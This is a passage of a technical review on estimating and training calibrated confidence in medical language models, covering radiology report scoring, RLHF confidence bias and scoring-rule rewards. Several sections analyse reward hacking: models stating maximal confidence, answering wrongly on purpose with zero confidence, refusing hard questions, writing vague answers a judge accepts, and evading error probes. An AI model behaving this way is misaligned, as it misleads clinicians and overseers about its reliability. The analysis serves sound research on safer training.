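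With the first model, RaDialog, the new method's uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.53 with quality measured by GREEN, compared with −0.39 for simple word similarity and −0.33 for the entropy of the output. However, GREEN is used in both the uncertainty score and the measure of quality, which favours the new method. When the researchers measured quality with RadCliQ instead, the new method's lead was much smaller, with a correlation of −0.41 compared with −0.37 for word similarity.

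Withholding the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the average GREEN score by 10%, but the benefit varied by finding. On X-rays showing a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can be an emergency), the correlation was only −0.08, which limits the method's use as a warning despite the average gain. The researchers attribute the weak correlation to the training data, in which about 1% of cases had a pneumothorax.

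The method for single sentences uses RadGraph, a program that extracts body parts and observations from a report and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. A sentence's uncertainty is the average share of its extracted items that are missing from the sampled reports. For example, "small left effusion" might give three items. If "effusion, present" appears in six of ten sampled reports, "left" in five and "small" in four, the uncertainty is 1 − 15/30 = 0.5.

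This formula ignores how the items relate to one another. If a sampled report describes a right-sided effusion and a clear left lung, it contains both "effusion, present" and "left", so the formula counts both items as agreeing with a left-sided effusion. A model whose sampled reports disagree on the side could therefore get a low uncertainty score.

In 83% of RaDialog's reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate. That figure should be compared with the result of choosing a sentence at random, which would also often pick a least accurate sentence if several tied. The least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59% of reports, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false sentences that the model repeats confidently. The second model gave nearly identical results.

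An accurate sentence can also have high uncertainty. In one example, a fully accurate sentence scored 0.47, so on average nearly half of its items were missing from the sampled reports. Some samples may simply have left the finding out.

### Omissions

None of these sentence, claim or token scores can detect an omission, because they apply only to text in the summary. If a summary doesn't tell a patient to stop taking ibuprofen after starting an anticoagulant, there is no claim to turn into a question and no token to score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their sentence-level method.

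In the summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues generated, omitted key facts were more common than unsupported statements. The same two annotators marked the key facts in each record and counted those missing from the summary.

| Model and examples it learned from | Unsupported statements | Missing key facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 doctors' summaries | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, the same with unsupported text removed | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
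| GPT-4, five doctors' summaries | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five with unsupported text removed | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the training examples cut Llama's unsupported statements by 40% but left its omissions almost unchanged. A hospital that tracked only unsupported statements would see a clear improvement but miss the omissions, which are the larger problem. A very short summary can also get a low uncertainty score because it contains fewer statements that could be flagged.

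Sampling could also detect some omissions if a program checked whether facts in the sampled summaries appear in the one shown to the patient. If eight of ten sampled summaries mention a follow-up scan and the one shown doesn't, the scan is probably worth adding. The report-level score for X-rays may already do a little of this, because it treats each sampled report as the reference. But this method would miss a fact that the model leaves out every time. To find such a fact, a person or program has to start from the record, as the annotators did, decide which facts are important, and check whether each one is in the summary. The model's uncertainty about what it wrote doesn't help determine which facts are important.

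## What each estimate would reward if it were used in training

An uncertainty score that predicts a finished model's errors may still make a bad training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. Over thousands of updates, the model tends to learn whatever raises the reward most easily. When the reward is an uncertainty score, the easiest way to raise it may not involve improving the answer or stating doubt more honestly.

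### Human preference and confident wording

Developers commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers to a prompt $x$, and a second network, the reward model $R$, learns to give the chosen answer $y_c$ a higher score than the rejected one $y_r$ by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\big)$$

The language model then learns to write answers that $R$ scores highly. The formula includes which answer the raters preferred, but not whether either answer was correct.

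Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers with known preferences and added a line with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy the better score, even if raters had rejected the answer. With such a reward, "pulmonary embolism, confidence 9" would score higher than "pulmonary embolism, confidence 2" whether or not the patient had an embolism.

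The raters never saw these added lines, so the test shows a bias in the reward models but only suggests one in the raters. The reward models may have learned it from preferred answers that sounded confident. Leng and colleagues used general preference data, so reward models trained on clinicians' ratings could have a weaker or stronger bias.

They also compared models before and after RLHF on a set of common-sense questions. The models gave a range of confidence scores before RLHF and mostly scores near the top afterward. In another test, they trained Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The model reasoned before answering. The average confidence in the table is an estimate, calculated by adding the reported ECE to the accuracy, and is exact if the model was overconfident at every level.

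| Questions | Before RLHF | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| School science | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Common misconceptions | 86% | 88% | 96% |
| Professional knowledge | 89% | 89% | 98% |

Ordinary RLHF barely changed these averages. Confidence rose mainly when the reward model scored answers that contained a confidence number. AUROC was also lower with the confidence requests than with ordinary RLHF on five of the six datasets. These results come close to showing directly what happens when a biased judge rewards stated confidence.

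The paper says that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of 12 comparisons. Higher accuracy explains at least some of that fall. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while the estimated confidence rose from 98% to almost 100%, so the gap narrowed only because accuracy improved.

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. However, a chosen answer may simply be the better of two wrong ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ a running average of such scores and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

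$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)\big(s-\tfrac12\big)$$

This is a straight line in $s$, so the best choice is always an extreme. The model should state 100% if its expected score is above average and 0% otherwise.

Both repairs usually lowered the ECE, but the second sometimes did so without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the questions about common misconceptions, the second repair cut Llama's ECE from 0.47 to 0.33, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.59 to 0.52. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) later tested both repairs on trivia questions and measured AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, only slightly better than chance.

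### Stated confidence and token probability as rewards

Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right and $c$ the confidence it states, both between 0 and 1. If the reward is $c$ itself, the model earns most by always stating 100%. Checking the answer isn't enough to fix this. Suppose that the model gains $c$ for a right answer and loses $c$ for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

$$pc-(1-p)c=(2p-1)c$$

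For a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right, this is $0.2c$, which is still highest at 100%.

Token probability has a similar flaw, because rewarding it would make the model's most likely wording even more likely, whether or not the answer is true. Using the mean over tokens would also reward padding with routine words, as in the earlier treatment example. P(True) would reward the model for judging its own answers true, which it could learn to do without improving them.

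### Agreement and semantic entropy as rewards

A model can raise agreement, and lower semantic entropy, by giving the same answer every time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, trained models this way on purpose, to improve their reasoning without an answer key. Their method, EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), samples $G$ answers to a question and groups them by meaning. Each answer $i$ in a group of size $n_c$ gets the reward

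$$r_i=\frac{n_c}{G}$$

The program then subtracts the average reward for that question and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

The chest-pain example with ten answers shows the effect. The average reward is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.18.

| Diagnosis | Answers | Reward | After normalisation |
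|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 6 | 0.6 | +0.78 |
| Pneumonia | 3 | 0.3 | −0.89 |
| Pericarditis | 1 | 0.1 | −2.00 |

These numbers are the same whichever diagnosis is right, so if the patient has pneumonia, the update makes the right answer rarer. The average reward equals the sum of the groups' squared shares, which reaches its maximum of 1 when all ten answers match.

Training that rewards low semantic entropy can still improve accuracy. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer in seven samples out of ten and the same wrong answer in the other three. On the remaining 40, it gives one wrong answer in four samples, the right answer in two, and three other wrong answers in two, one and one. A single sampled answer is then right 50% of the time. Semantic entropy is lower on the first group of questions, so it detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74.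 If training continues until the model always gives the answer that was originally most common, accuracy rises to 60%. But semantic entropy is now zero on every question, including the 40 where the model always gives the same wrong answer, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues found large gains in accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on 20,000 problems without answers, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1%. The same model trained with the correct answers averaged 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B model improved from 32.1% to 50.1%, while training with correct answers raised its score to 54.5%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning how to respond to the test, because the model scored 46.8% without this training when its prompt included five worked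 examples.

They trained only on questions whose entropy lay between two thresholds, because a model could become confident in a wrong but frequent answer. The upper threshold removes questions on which the model is mostly guessing, and the lower one removes those on which its answers already agree. This probably reduces the problem, but a question that the model answers wrongly six times out of ten can still pass both thresholds.

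During training, semantic entropy fell steadily as accuracy rose. The main results include accuracy, entropy and pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right), but neither ECE nor AUROC, so they don't show whether the trained model's entropy still predicts its errors.

On pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right, the trained model did better than the original with up to a few dozen attempts. With many more, the original caught up and sometimes overtook it. The training seems to have made answers the model could already produce more frequent, and it may have made some rare right answers rarer. Training with right answers had the same effect, so the entropy reward isn't the only possible cause. Losing rare right answers would matter to a clinician who uses repeated samples as a list of diagnoses to consider.

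Vague answers and refusals would also earn this reward. For example, ten replies of "a problem with the heart or lungs" all mean the same thing. Such answers were hard to give to the mathematics problems, which each required a definite result, but they are easy to give to a question about treatment.

A model trained against a probe may learn to change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects its errors, even though the model still makes them.

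All these estimates are safer to use as training labels than as rewards. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe work in which researchers estimate confidence from agreement, token probabilities or a probe, and then train the model to state that number. If six of ten samples name embolism, the model learns to write "60%". This training doesn't reward agreement between answers, so it doesn't push the model to repeat itself. However, the labels carry over any faults in the estimate. If the model made the same error in every sample, the agreement label would be 100%.

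### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule avoids this by comparing the stated confidence with whether the answer was right. The logarithmic rule pays $\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Both are negative or zero, so the reward is really a penalty. Its expected value and slope are

$$E(c)=p\ln c+(1-p)\ln(1-c),\qquad E'(c)=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}=\frac{p-c}{c(1-c)}$$

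The slope is positive while $c$ is below $p$ and negative once it is above, so the expected reward is highest at $c=p$.

The Brier rule pays $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. Expanding the squares gives

$$E(c)=-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is zero only at $c=p$, so an honest report again scores best. The table compares the two rules with the straight-line reward for a diagnosis that has a 60% chance of being right.

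| Stated confidence | Gain or lose $c$ | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.18 | −0.33 | −0.98 |
| 99% | 0.20 | −0.39 | −1.85 |

Neither rule requires knowing $p$. Each answer is marked only right or wrong, and the averages in the table emerge over many similar answers. The model must learn from experience which kinds of answer tend to be right. An error that the model makes consistently is still marked wrong, so this reward can teach the model to doubt an answer even when its sampled answers agree.

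The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer given at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the logarithmic penalty rises to 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore treat any confidence above 99.9% as 99.9%, and any below 0.1% as 0.1%.

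### When the reward also trains the answer

These proofs assume the answer is fixed. If training can also change the answer, the model can raise its reward by changing $p$. Under the Brier rule, a model that states its confidence honestly has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. The model can therefore earn the same reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating zero confidence, which is much easier than solving a hard case. The logarithmic rule has the same loophole. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which training on either rule alone drove a small model's accuracy to almost zero.

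The obvious remedy is to add 1 point for a right answer. With the Brier rule, an honest model then expects

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$ throughout, so a better answer always pays. With the logarithmic rule, the expected reward is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.648. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it pays more than an honest attempt at any question on which the model's chance is below 65%. Doubling the Brier penalty reopens the loophole as well, for chances below 50%.

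| Chance of being right | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The last column is lowest at a chance of about 27%. Below that, a small improvement in the answer lowers the expected reward, so training would push the model towards giving up. Above 27%, small improvements raise the expected reward, but giving up still gives a higher reward until the chance reaches 65%.

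Training with correctness and the logarithm can teach a model not to answer hard questions. GPT-4 was right on 32% of the case reports that Savage and colleagues used. If it had been equally likely to be right on every report, it would have earned more under this reward by answering none of them, and about 64 correct diagnoses out of 200 would have been lost. Tan and colleagues saw this on one set of reading questions, where accuracy on the hardest fell from 21% to 2%. Some of the responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A hospital might welcome "I don't know" when the model is guessing, but probably not when it would have been right six times in ten.

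There is a simple test for the loophole, which follows from their analysis. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If honesty is optimal, a small increase in $p$ changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)\big]=f(p)-g(p)$$

so a right answer must never pay less than a wrong one given with the same confidence. With the logarithm, a right answer given at 10% confidence earns $1+\ln 0.1=-1.30$, while a wrong one earns $\ln 0.9=-0.11$. The model would lose more for being right than for being wrong. With correctness and the Brier rule, the difference is $2c$, which is never negative.

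Giving the logarithm less weight can remove most of the loophole. Tan and colleagues multiply it by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, which is enough for any confidence above 1/203. Clipping the stated confidence so that it never falls below 1/203 removes the remaining cases.

### Choosing a rule for a clinic

These rewards can also be read as the average verdict of many users. Kalai and colleagues proposed a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, so that answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. A user with $t=0.5$ finds a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good, while for a user with $t=0.9$ it is nine times as bad. Suppose that each user relies on an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds their own threshold, and give each threshold a weight $w(t)$. The average is then

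$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues show that any such reward with non-negative weights (and finite integrals) avoids the loophole. Setting $w(t)=2(1-t)$ gives exactly the reward that combines correctness and the Brier rule. This gives the most weight to users who accept a high risk of error, which may not suit a hospital.

Equal weights give $f(c)=c$ and $g(c)=c+\ln(1-c)$, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% lowers expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas the Brier rule lowers it by 0.04 in both cases. Stating the true probability still maximises expected reward under either rule. But training is never perfect, and a model trained with equal weights should tend to understate the true probability when it misses it.

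### Training only the confidence

The other remedy is to stop the reward from training the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model answer first and then treat that answer as fixed text, like the question. The model generates a confidence number in a separate step, and the logarithmic reward applies only to that number's tokens. The model can't gain reward by answering wrongly on purpose, because the answer is fixed before the rewarded step begins, so the 65% threshold no longer matters.

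The same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, so updates for one can still affect the other, although accuracy stayed nearly the same in the experiments. The method also doesn't train the model to give better answers. A hospital that wants better diagnoses would have to train for them separately or use a combined reward without the loophole.

### The judge of correctness

Both remedies still depend on how answers are marked. Bani-Harouni and colleagues marked multiple-choice answers by exact match and counted short free-text answers as correct if their word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.5. They suggest using a language model to judge other kinds of text but didn't test one. Under the overlap rule, the earlier apixaban answer with a tenfold overdose would count as correct, so the reward would teach the model to be confident in it.

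A scoring rule makes the model honest about the mark it expects, which may differ from the truth. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

$$q=ap+b(1-p)$$

With $a=0.95$ and $b=0.2$, training would reward a stated confidence of 65% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and 28% for one with a 10% chance. If these error rates are the same for all answers, ranking the answers by confidence still gives the right order, and a hospital could correct the stated confidences using a sample of expert-graded cases. The harm is greater if the judge repeatedly makes the same kind of error. A judge that overlooks wrong doses would produce a model that states high confidence in its doses even when they are wrong, and a test using the same judge would show excellent calibration.

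Rewarding correctness along with confidence adds a further risk, because the model can also learn to write answers that the judge accepts. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, and the model's stated confidence equals the probability $q$ that the judge accepts its answer, the expected reward is $q^2$. A vague diagnosis that always passes therefore gets a higher expected reward than a specific one that is usually right. Training only the confidence removes this incentive but doesn't correct the judge's marking errors.

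Tan and colleagues assume that each answer is either right or wrong and leave partial credit to future work. The Brier rule would also work with a grade $Y$ between 0 and 1, but the model would then score best by stating the expected grade. A confidence of 50% could mean an even chance of a perfect answer, or certainty that the drug is right and the dose is wrong. Grading the drug and the dose as separate claims, each with its own confidence, would distinguish these cases.

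Expert marks would be the most trustworthy reward, but reinforcement learning uses a great many of them. One experiment by Bani-Harouni and colleagues ran for 24,000 steps with a batch size of eight, or about 192,000 training examples. At three minutes each, marking that many answers would take one physician 9,600 hours. If the reward trains only the confidence, the answers need not change during training, so physicians could mark a few thousand answers once and the program could reuse those marks. The model might then memorise the marks instead of learning which answers are likely to be wrong, so the hospital would have to test it on answers left out of training.

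## Experiments that trained models to state calibrated confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their logarithmic reward on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B, which stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training took seven days on one GPU and left accuracy at 63%.

| Estimate on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Token probability | 0.32 | 0.78 |
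| Agreement between samples | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Before training, the model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or more. After training, it used a wider range, and a single score separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between repeated samples did. Stating the score added a few tokens to each answer.

Four other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91. Their calibration varied more, with ECE falling to 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B but only to 0.09–0.15 in Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen2.5 models. A probe had a lower ECE in all four.

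The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B to state a separate confidence for each answer on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions that each have many right answers. This task is a little closer to writing a summary with many claims. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded both correctness and calibration by giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about the question, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence.

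The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different paragraphs. Each prompt contained eight paragraphs. A third of the prompts included both relevant paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither. The model could therefore learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing, which would also be useful with an incomplete patient record. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, none of them medical.

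| Estimate | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, trained on correctness | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability, same model | 63% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, same model | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

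The model trained on correctness was wrong on 37% of the questions. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which is possible only if it stated about 100% confidence on practically every answer. Its token probabilities still ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so for familiar questions a hospital could rescale those probabilities and skip the confidence training. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR ranked answers better, even compared with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter classifier.

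RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on correctness. Damani and colleagues also tried a warm-up on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This version was the best calibrated on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly, possibly because the warm-up made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

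### Which rewards held up

Tan and colleagues compared rewards for training a model's answers and confidence together, using three small models and four datasets. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on the hardest questions in three of the datasets. "Reading" is their version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and "equal weights" is the rule described earlier that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence.

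| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31% | 40% | 20% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × logarithm | 31% | 43% | 21% |
| Equal weights | 32% | 29% | 19% |

The second and third rewards can both reward a deliberately wrong answer. This loophole did little damage on BigMath but destroyed accuracy on DeepMath, so a trial on one set of questions can't establish that such a reward is safe on another. The Brier combination and the reduced logarithm consistently gave results close to those from training on correctness.

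With equal weights, accuracy on DeepMath fell at every level of difficulty, from 53% to 33% on the easiest questions, even though the rule has no loophole and had looked attractive for a hospital. The theory doesn't predict this drop. The steep penalty for confident errors may make training harder, which the proofs wouldn't show because they describe the best possible policy, not how training reaches it.

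Calibration mostly matched the theory. Models trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and scoring rules that penalize overconfidence more heavily produced less of it. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where many responses broke the required format, which lowered accuracy and distorted the comparison. Gemma 4 needed a different training algorithm for stability. On this evidence, correctness plus the ordinary Brier rule is the safest default of the rewards tested, though the largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

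A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each refusal by how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. If the model gives eight replies, of which six are wrong, one is right and one is "I don't know", the refusal earns about +0.46 under the default settings. If six are right and one is wrong, it earns about −0.46. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, less a Brier penalty on the answer's token probability.

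This reduced average ECE by 31% across two models and three general datasets, all with supporting documents in the prompt. The measured confidence is token probability, so a reader would see only the answer or the refusal.

### Tests on medical exam questions

The TriviaQA-trained model from *Rewarding Doubt* also answered MedQA questions, without any medical training. Its ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.45 for the original model, and its AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.51. A probe trained on the same trivia reached an AUROC of 0.55. The confidence training transferred to medicine better than the probe, but the result is still modest. Bentegeac and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 on MedQA using the similar Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for the answer letters, with no confidence training.

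On common-sense questions, the same model's ECE barely changed after training (from 0.28 to 0.29), but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Judged by ECE alone, the training would seem not to have transferred.

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tested RLCR's reward on medical questions with Llama 3.2 3B. On MedQA, the model answered 64% of questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.66 and an ECE of 0.10. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, it answered only 13% correctly, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.54. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on this set was about 67%. Asking it for a probability for every option before its final confidence lowered the ECE only to 0.49 and left the AUROC near chance.

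So the training didn't help find errors on the questions where this model made most of its errors. A model that can answer almost none of these questions may have little internal information to report, but this one also failed to learn to state low confidence on all of them, which it could have done without that information.

### Confidence for whole radiology reports

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) applied the logarithmic reward to clinical free text. Its method, ConRad, trains MedGemma 4B, Google's small medical model for text and images, to write the findings of a chest X-ray and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The images and reference reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of hospital X-rays, and 3,000 examples were enough for training.

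The mark for each report is its GREEN score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and comes from an automatic comparison with the radiologist's report. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also used GREEN. The reward is the earlier formula for the expected value of the logarithmic rule, except that this score replaces $p$. Training again updates only the confidence tokens. The table compares ConRad with other estimates, using the correlation between confidence and GREEN instead of AUROC because the mark is continuous.

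| Estimate | ECE | Correlation with GREEN | Average GREEN of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.642 | 0.136 | 0.257 |
| Token probability | 0.531 | 0.340 | 0.286 |
| Self-consistency (sample agreement) | 0.436 | 0.333 | 0.297 |
| P(True) | 0.399 | 0.166 | 0.287 |
| Stated confidence, supervised training | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Trained probe | 0.121 | 0.372 | 0.299 |
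| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 | 0.252 |

ConRad had the lowest ECE and the highest correlation with GREEN, but its lead over the probe is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap for both ECE (0.093 to 0.118 against 0.110 to 0.135) and correlation (0.372 to 0.487 against 0.318 to 0.422). Its lead over the methods that need no training is clearer, although its confidence accounts for only about 19% of the variation in GREEN (the squared correlation).

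Supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate the same scores as text, did much worse. Bani-Harouni and colleagues explain that this kind of training handles the numbers as unrelated labels, so if the right number is 4, writing 5 is as wrong as writing 10. Under the scoring rule, 5 earns more than 10, so the model can learn that neighbouring numbers mean similar things.

Asking for a confidence also made the reports worse. Even before training, MedGemma's average GREEN score was 0.283 when it wrote only a report and 0.257 when it also had to state a confidence. ConRad averaged 0.252, about a tenth lower than MedGemma's report-only score. The researchers attribute the drop to a prompt unlike those in MedGemma's original training. Letting the model finish its report under the usual prompt and asking for the confidence separately, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, might avoid this drop.

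### What the number under a report means

Because the mark is a grade, the best confidence to state is the expected GREEN score. A 3 under a report therefore means an expected score of 0.3, not a 30% chance that the report is correct. Reports with a 3 could average 0.3 even if every one of them contained a serious error. A radiologist who read the number as a probability of correctness would trust the reports too much.

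The low ECE is also weaker evidence than it looks. A program that wrote 3 under every report would have an ECE of about 0.05 (0.3 − 0.252), half that of ConRad, but wouldn't help anyone choose which reports to check. Comparing ECE also favours ConRad and the probe over the untrained methods, because nobody rescaled token probability or self-consistency using the 3,000 training reports. Correlation is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale.

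The researchers then tested ConRad, without further training, on X-rays from a second collection, IU-Xray. ECE was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. They don't report a correlation for IU-Xray, but ConRad probably didn't get this result by repeating one confidence score. If the untrained model's confidence averaged about 0.9 on both datasets, the average GREEN on IU-Xray was near 0.6, far above the 0.25 on MIMIC-CXR. ConRad's average confidence must then have been higher on IU-Xray by roughly 0.2 or more to stay so close to the average GREEN. This suggests that its confidence depended on the images or the reports, at least enough to be higher on an easier dataset.

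Three raters also scored each sentence of 50 reports on a five-point scale from "reject" to "accept". The correlation between confidence and the average rating rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27 after. With 50 reports, the 95% interval for the correlation after training is about zero to 0.5, so the result agrees with the automatic score but adds little certainty.

A stricter criterion counted a report as acceptable only if most raters gave every sentence at least a 4. After training, the AUROC on this criterion was 0.61, up from 0.49, and the ECE was 0.22, down from 0.84. An ECE of 0.84 implies that very few reports passed, about three of the 50 if confidence before training again averaged about 0.9. An AUROC based on three acceptable reports has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The raters scored only the sentences present, so their scores don't reflect findings that a report left out.

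### Confidence for each sentence

In a second version of ConRad, the model states a confidence after every sentence. That confidence is scored against whether the reference report supports the sentence, so it does estimate a probability. Training on 1,500 examples raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633 and lowered ECE from 0.438 to 0.239. The table shows what remains when a program keeps only the more confident sentences.

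| Confidence required | Sentences kept | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,317 | 42% |
| 8 or more, before training | 5,128 | 45% |
| 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

After training, sentences given higher confidence were reliably more likely to be supported by the reference, whereas before training confidence hardly predicted support. But the model remained overconfident, as about 19 of the 53 sentences given the highest possible confidence lacked support.

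Flagging sentences by confidence would help a radiologist only slightly. Flagging every sentence with a confidence below 8 would send 67% of the sentences for review and catch about 75% of the unsupported ones, while flagging 67% at random would catch 67%. Deleting the flagged sentences would be worse, because many are right. When the researchers kept only sentences with a confidence of 10, the average GREEN score of the remaining text fell from 0.262 to 0.097. They therefore recommend flagging sentences rather than deleting them.

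### A diagnostic agent with confidence at each step

*Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic reward in a system that orders tests. The data come from 2,400 hospital patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. In one role, Qwen2.5 7B names the most likely diagnosis and states its confidence in it. In a second role, it reads both and either requests another test or gives a final diagnosis.

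Training alternated between three goals: naming the right diagnosis, stating a calibrated confidence, and reaching a correct final diagnosis with inexpensive tests. The accuracy of the working diagnosis rose from 75.7% to 81.9%, and its ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.037. Across the four diseases, the final diagnosis was right for an average of 65% of patients before training and 81% after. The average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296.

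It isn't clear how much the confidence training contributed. Calibration was already good before training, and if the model was slightly overconfident at that point, the gain in accuracy alone could explain the lower ECE. The researchers didn't measure AUROC for the confidence. In a version without the cost penalty, removing the first role lowered average accuracy from 82% to 79%, but that removed the working diagnosis as well as the confidence.

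This experiment marks answers against the diagnoses in the patients' records, which is a strength because the marking doesn't rely on word overlap or a language model's judgment. However, the prompt lists the four possible diseases, and every patient has one of them. Good calibration among these four doesn't guarantee low confidence when none of them is correct, such as when a patient has gastroenteritis, as in the earlier example of stomach pain and nausea.

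### Questions about medical images

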